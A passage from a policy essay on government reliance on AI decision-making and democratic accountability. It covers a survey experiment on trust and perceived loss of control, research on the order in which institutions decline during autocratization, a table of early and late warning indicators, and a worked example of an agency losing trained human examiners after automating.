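- the same benefits plus a warning that the government could become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

After each description, participants reported how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control was slipping away. One statement used to measure this feeling was that decisions affecting their lives "are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Describing only the benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the sense of lost control, which started at 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, by 0.36 points.

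The warnings had much larger effects. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 for the warnings about dependence and opacity, and to 5.36 for the warning about decisions that people couldn't challenge. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the risk that early gains in efficiency win support for AI and people notice the drawbacks only after the government has come to rely on it.

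The experiment measured how participants felt about hypothetical descriptions, not how much control anyone has over the state. It also didn't describe an equally efficient reform without AI, so some of the 0.36-point rise may be a reaction to change in general. The warnings' large effects are less surprising, because those participants had just read about the dangers. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat rising trust as evidence that citizens or courts have kept their power.

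### Early and late signs

Courts and legislatures have usually been the first to weaken when democracies decline. *How Autocratization Unfolds* examines 63 episodes between 1900 and 2022 in which countries became more autocratic, and identifies the order in which 31 variables declined. Checks by other state institutions generally declined first, then checks by the media and civil society, and finally elections. An earlier version of the study, *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, found the same order in 69 episodes, most clearly in countries with little democratic experience.

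This makes interbranch indicators a reasonable early warning of wider democratic decline. But both samples contain only countries that became more autocratic, so they can't show how often weakened courts recover before anything else declines. The order could also be different with AI. A state might stop needing its citizens' labor before any court lost power, and then the strike and revenue measures would change first.

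| Likely timing | Indicator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Unpublished changes to operative rules; errors in ministers' forecasts; number of officials who can still decide cases by hand | An agency can record these within weeks, before anyone sues |
| Later | Correction rate; time to carry out a court order or an amendment | Cases and laws take months or years to produce a result |
| Often after reversal has become hard | National expert ratings; public alarm; elections that no longer change policy | These depend on many people noticing what happened inside agencies |

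The loss of trained staff is easy to overlook because it causes no visible harm while the software works. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Suppose an agency has 400 examiners when it automates and needs 200 to keep up with claims by hand. If it stops training new examiners and loses 15% of those who remain each year, it would have about 209 after four years and 177 after five. During the fifth year, it would lose the ability to return quickly to processing claims by hand.

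Litigation could easily take longer than that. If a tribunal first ruled against the software in the third year, and the agency kept using it for almost three more, as the department behind Robodebt did, only about 150 examiners would be left. A court could then rule against the agency and still not get the remedy it ordered, at least until the agency had trained more examiners. Keeping 200 examiners in practice on a random share of claims would cost money every year, but it would let the agency return to human examiners and give researchers human decisions to compare with the software's.
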